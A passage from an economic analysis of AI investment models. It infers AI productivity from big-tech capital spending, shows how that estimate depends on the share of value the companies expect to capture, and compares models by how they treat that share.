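GATE uses the benefits of AI to calculate how much to invest. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) instead uses the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify that spending.

| Year | Capital spending of the five companies |
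|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

Spending rose 69% in 2025 and should nearly double in 2026, much faster than the 22% growth in chips that Davidson assumed after his wake-up. (Some of the difference is price, because he was estimating the number of chips.)

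Wachter and Wachter assumed that equipment loses 25% of its value each year. Spending of $155 billion would then just maintain a stock worth $620 billion, which they took as the starting point. If productivity rises by a factor B, companies want B times as much capital. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they have to replace worn-out equipment in the first year, expand to the new level, and maintain that level for three more years:

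2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

The left side is total spending from 2024 to 2027 in billions of dollars. Solving for B gives 2.69, so the companies are behaving as if AI had made this capital almost 2.7 times as productive.

To turn this into a forecast, Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. AI adds 5% to US output by 2030 with no further jumps, 20% with one, and 58% with two.

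The companies in this model need no AI revenue before they invest, because investors supply as much capital as the companies want at a required return of 15% a year. A company keeps investing until an extra dollar of equipment brings in only 40 cents a year, just enough to cover the 15% return and the equipment's 25% annual loss of value. How much it invests therefore depends on how much of the equipment's output it expects to keep.

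Wachter and Wachter's formula has no separate term for this, but we can add one. If companies keep a share k of what their capital produces, the amount of capital they want is proportional to productivity × k^1.5. (The 1.5 follows from their assumption that capital accounts for a third of output.) If k is low but stays the same, it cancels out when we compare spending before and after the jump, and the answer is still 2.69. If companies expect their share to change, the same spending implies a very different jump in productivity:

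| Expected share, compared with 2022 | Rise in productivity needed to explain the spending |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 7.6 times |
| The same | 2.7 times |
| 25% larger | 1.9 times |
| 50% larger | 1.5 times |
| Twice as large | None |

Owners of compute have some reason to expect a larger share, since scarce chips let them charge more. If they expect a 25% larger share, productivity has risen by a factor of only 1.9. Three jumps of that size would make AI capital about 7 times as productive, compared with 19.5 times in Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic case. If competition will instead reduce their share, they must be counting on a larger jump in productivity.

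The companies' expectations may also be inconsistent with one another. If each of the five expects to win 40% of a market in which the average share can only be 20%, together they expect to keep twice as much as they can. According to the last row of the table, that alone would explain all of their spending. Wachter and Wachter recognise this problem and compare it to a research race in which each competitor invests as if it will win. As a check, they repeated the calculation for each company separately, as though it would be the sole survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so no single company accounts for the result, but each figure still depends on the company being right about what it will keep.

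They also mention an error in the other direction. A company with monopoly power might hold back investment to keep prices high, so a given amount of spending would imply a larger rise in productivity. The investment boom might also be a bubble, in which case the spending would be evidence of what managers believed but not much evidence about AI.

The five companies mostly own data centres, and they can profit from AI even if model developers never do. High capital spending is therefore weak evidence that investors expect model developers to capture a large share of the value AI creates.

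### Models that include profit or competition

A few theoretical models come closer to the self-financing loop. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes the operating profit from AI products and the share of it that companies reinvest. Capital pays for compute, energy and data, which make AI more capable. The money available changes according to this equation:

Change in capital = r × K^ζ − δ × K − χ

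K is capital, r measures how strongly companies reinvest, ζ is the returns to scale, δ is depreciation, and χ is the cost of operating AI and complying with rules. If K is $100 billion, ζ is 1, r is 50%, δ is 30% and χ is $5 billion, capital grows by $15 billion a year. If a lower capture share cut r in half, capital would shrink by $10 billion a year. There is therefore a threshold for r below which capital shrinks, much like the break-even capture share. But r is an input, so the model doesn't explain why competition might make it rise or fall.

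*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) focuses on that missing part. It treats a trained AI model as an asset whose value depends on how much better it is than rivals' models, so when one company invests in a better model, its rivals' existing models lose value. In the earlier pricing examples, a better alternative likewise lowered the most that a frontier developer could charge.

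The same theory predicts that cheaper, more efficient AI will increase both the industry's revenue and total demand for compute under fairly general conditions. Investment could then remain high even as individual models quickly lose value. The theory covers competition among developers and the companies that build on their models, but it does not simulate how fast AI would transform the whole economy.

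### Three ways of treating capture

The models fall into three groups according to what would happen if developers captured less.

| Treatment | Model | Who decides how much to invest | Source of the money | Where a capture share would enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capture assumed | GATE | Social planner | All world output | The return on chips and research, and the budget |
| Full capture assumed | *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* | The model finds the best level for the economy | Total output | The return on AI investment, and the budget |
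| Full capture assumed | Wachter and Wachter | Owners of data centres | Investors who want a 15% return | The income from each unit of capital |
| Irrelevant by construction | Fixed saving rate | Nobody, because the rate is fixed | Total output | Different saving rates for developers and others |
| Irrelevant by construction | Davidson | Nobody, because growth rates are assumed | Unspecified, up to 10% of world output | The growth of spending after the wake-up |
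| Irrelevant by construction | AI 2027 | Chip supply sets total compute | Revenue projected alongside costs | A limit on what the leading company can buy |
| Capture modelled | *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* | Companies that reinvest part of their profit | Profit from AI products | The amount of profit |
| Capture modelled | *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* | Competing developers | Returns from selling AI | The gap in ability between rivals |

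Two of these placements are debatable. GATE's wedge moves it slightly towards the third group, but only for research that improves efficiency. Wachter and Wachter's model is in the first group because its companies keep everything their capital produces, but the estimated rise in productivity would be the same if they kept a smaller, constant share.

The second group's models can still give accurate forecasts if investors keep paying. Davidson's growth rates were too low for the years since he wrote, even though developers' revenue covered only part of the spending. The first group's models are more useful for estimating how much investment would be worthwhile for society. To forecast compute from developers' earnings, we would need to combine the third group's two models, so that competition determines profit and profit determines how much compute each developer can buy.
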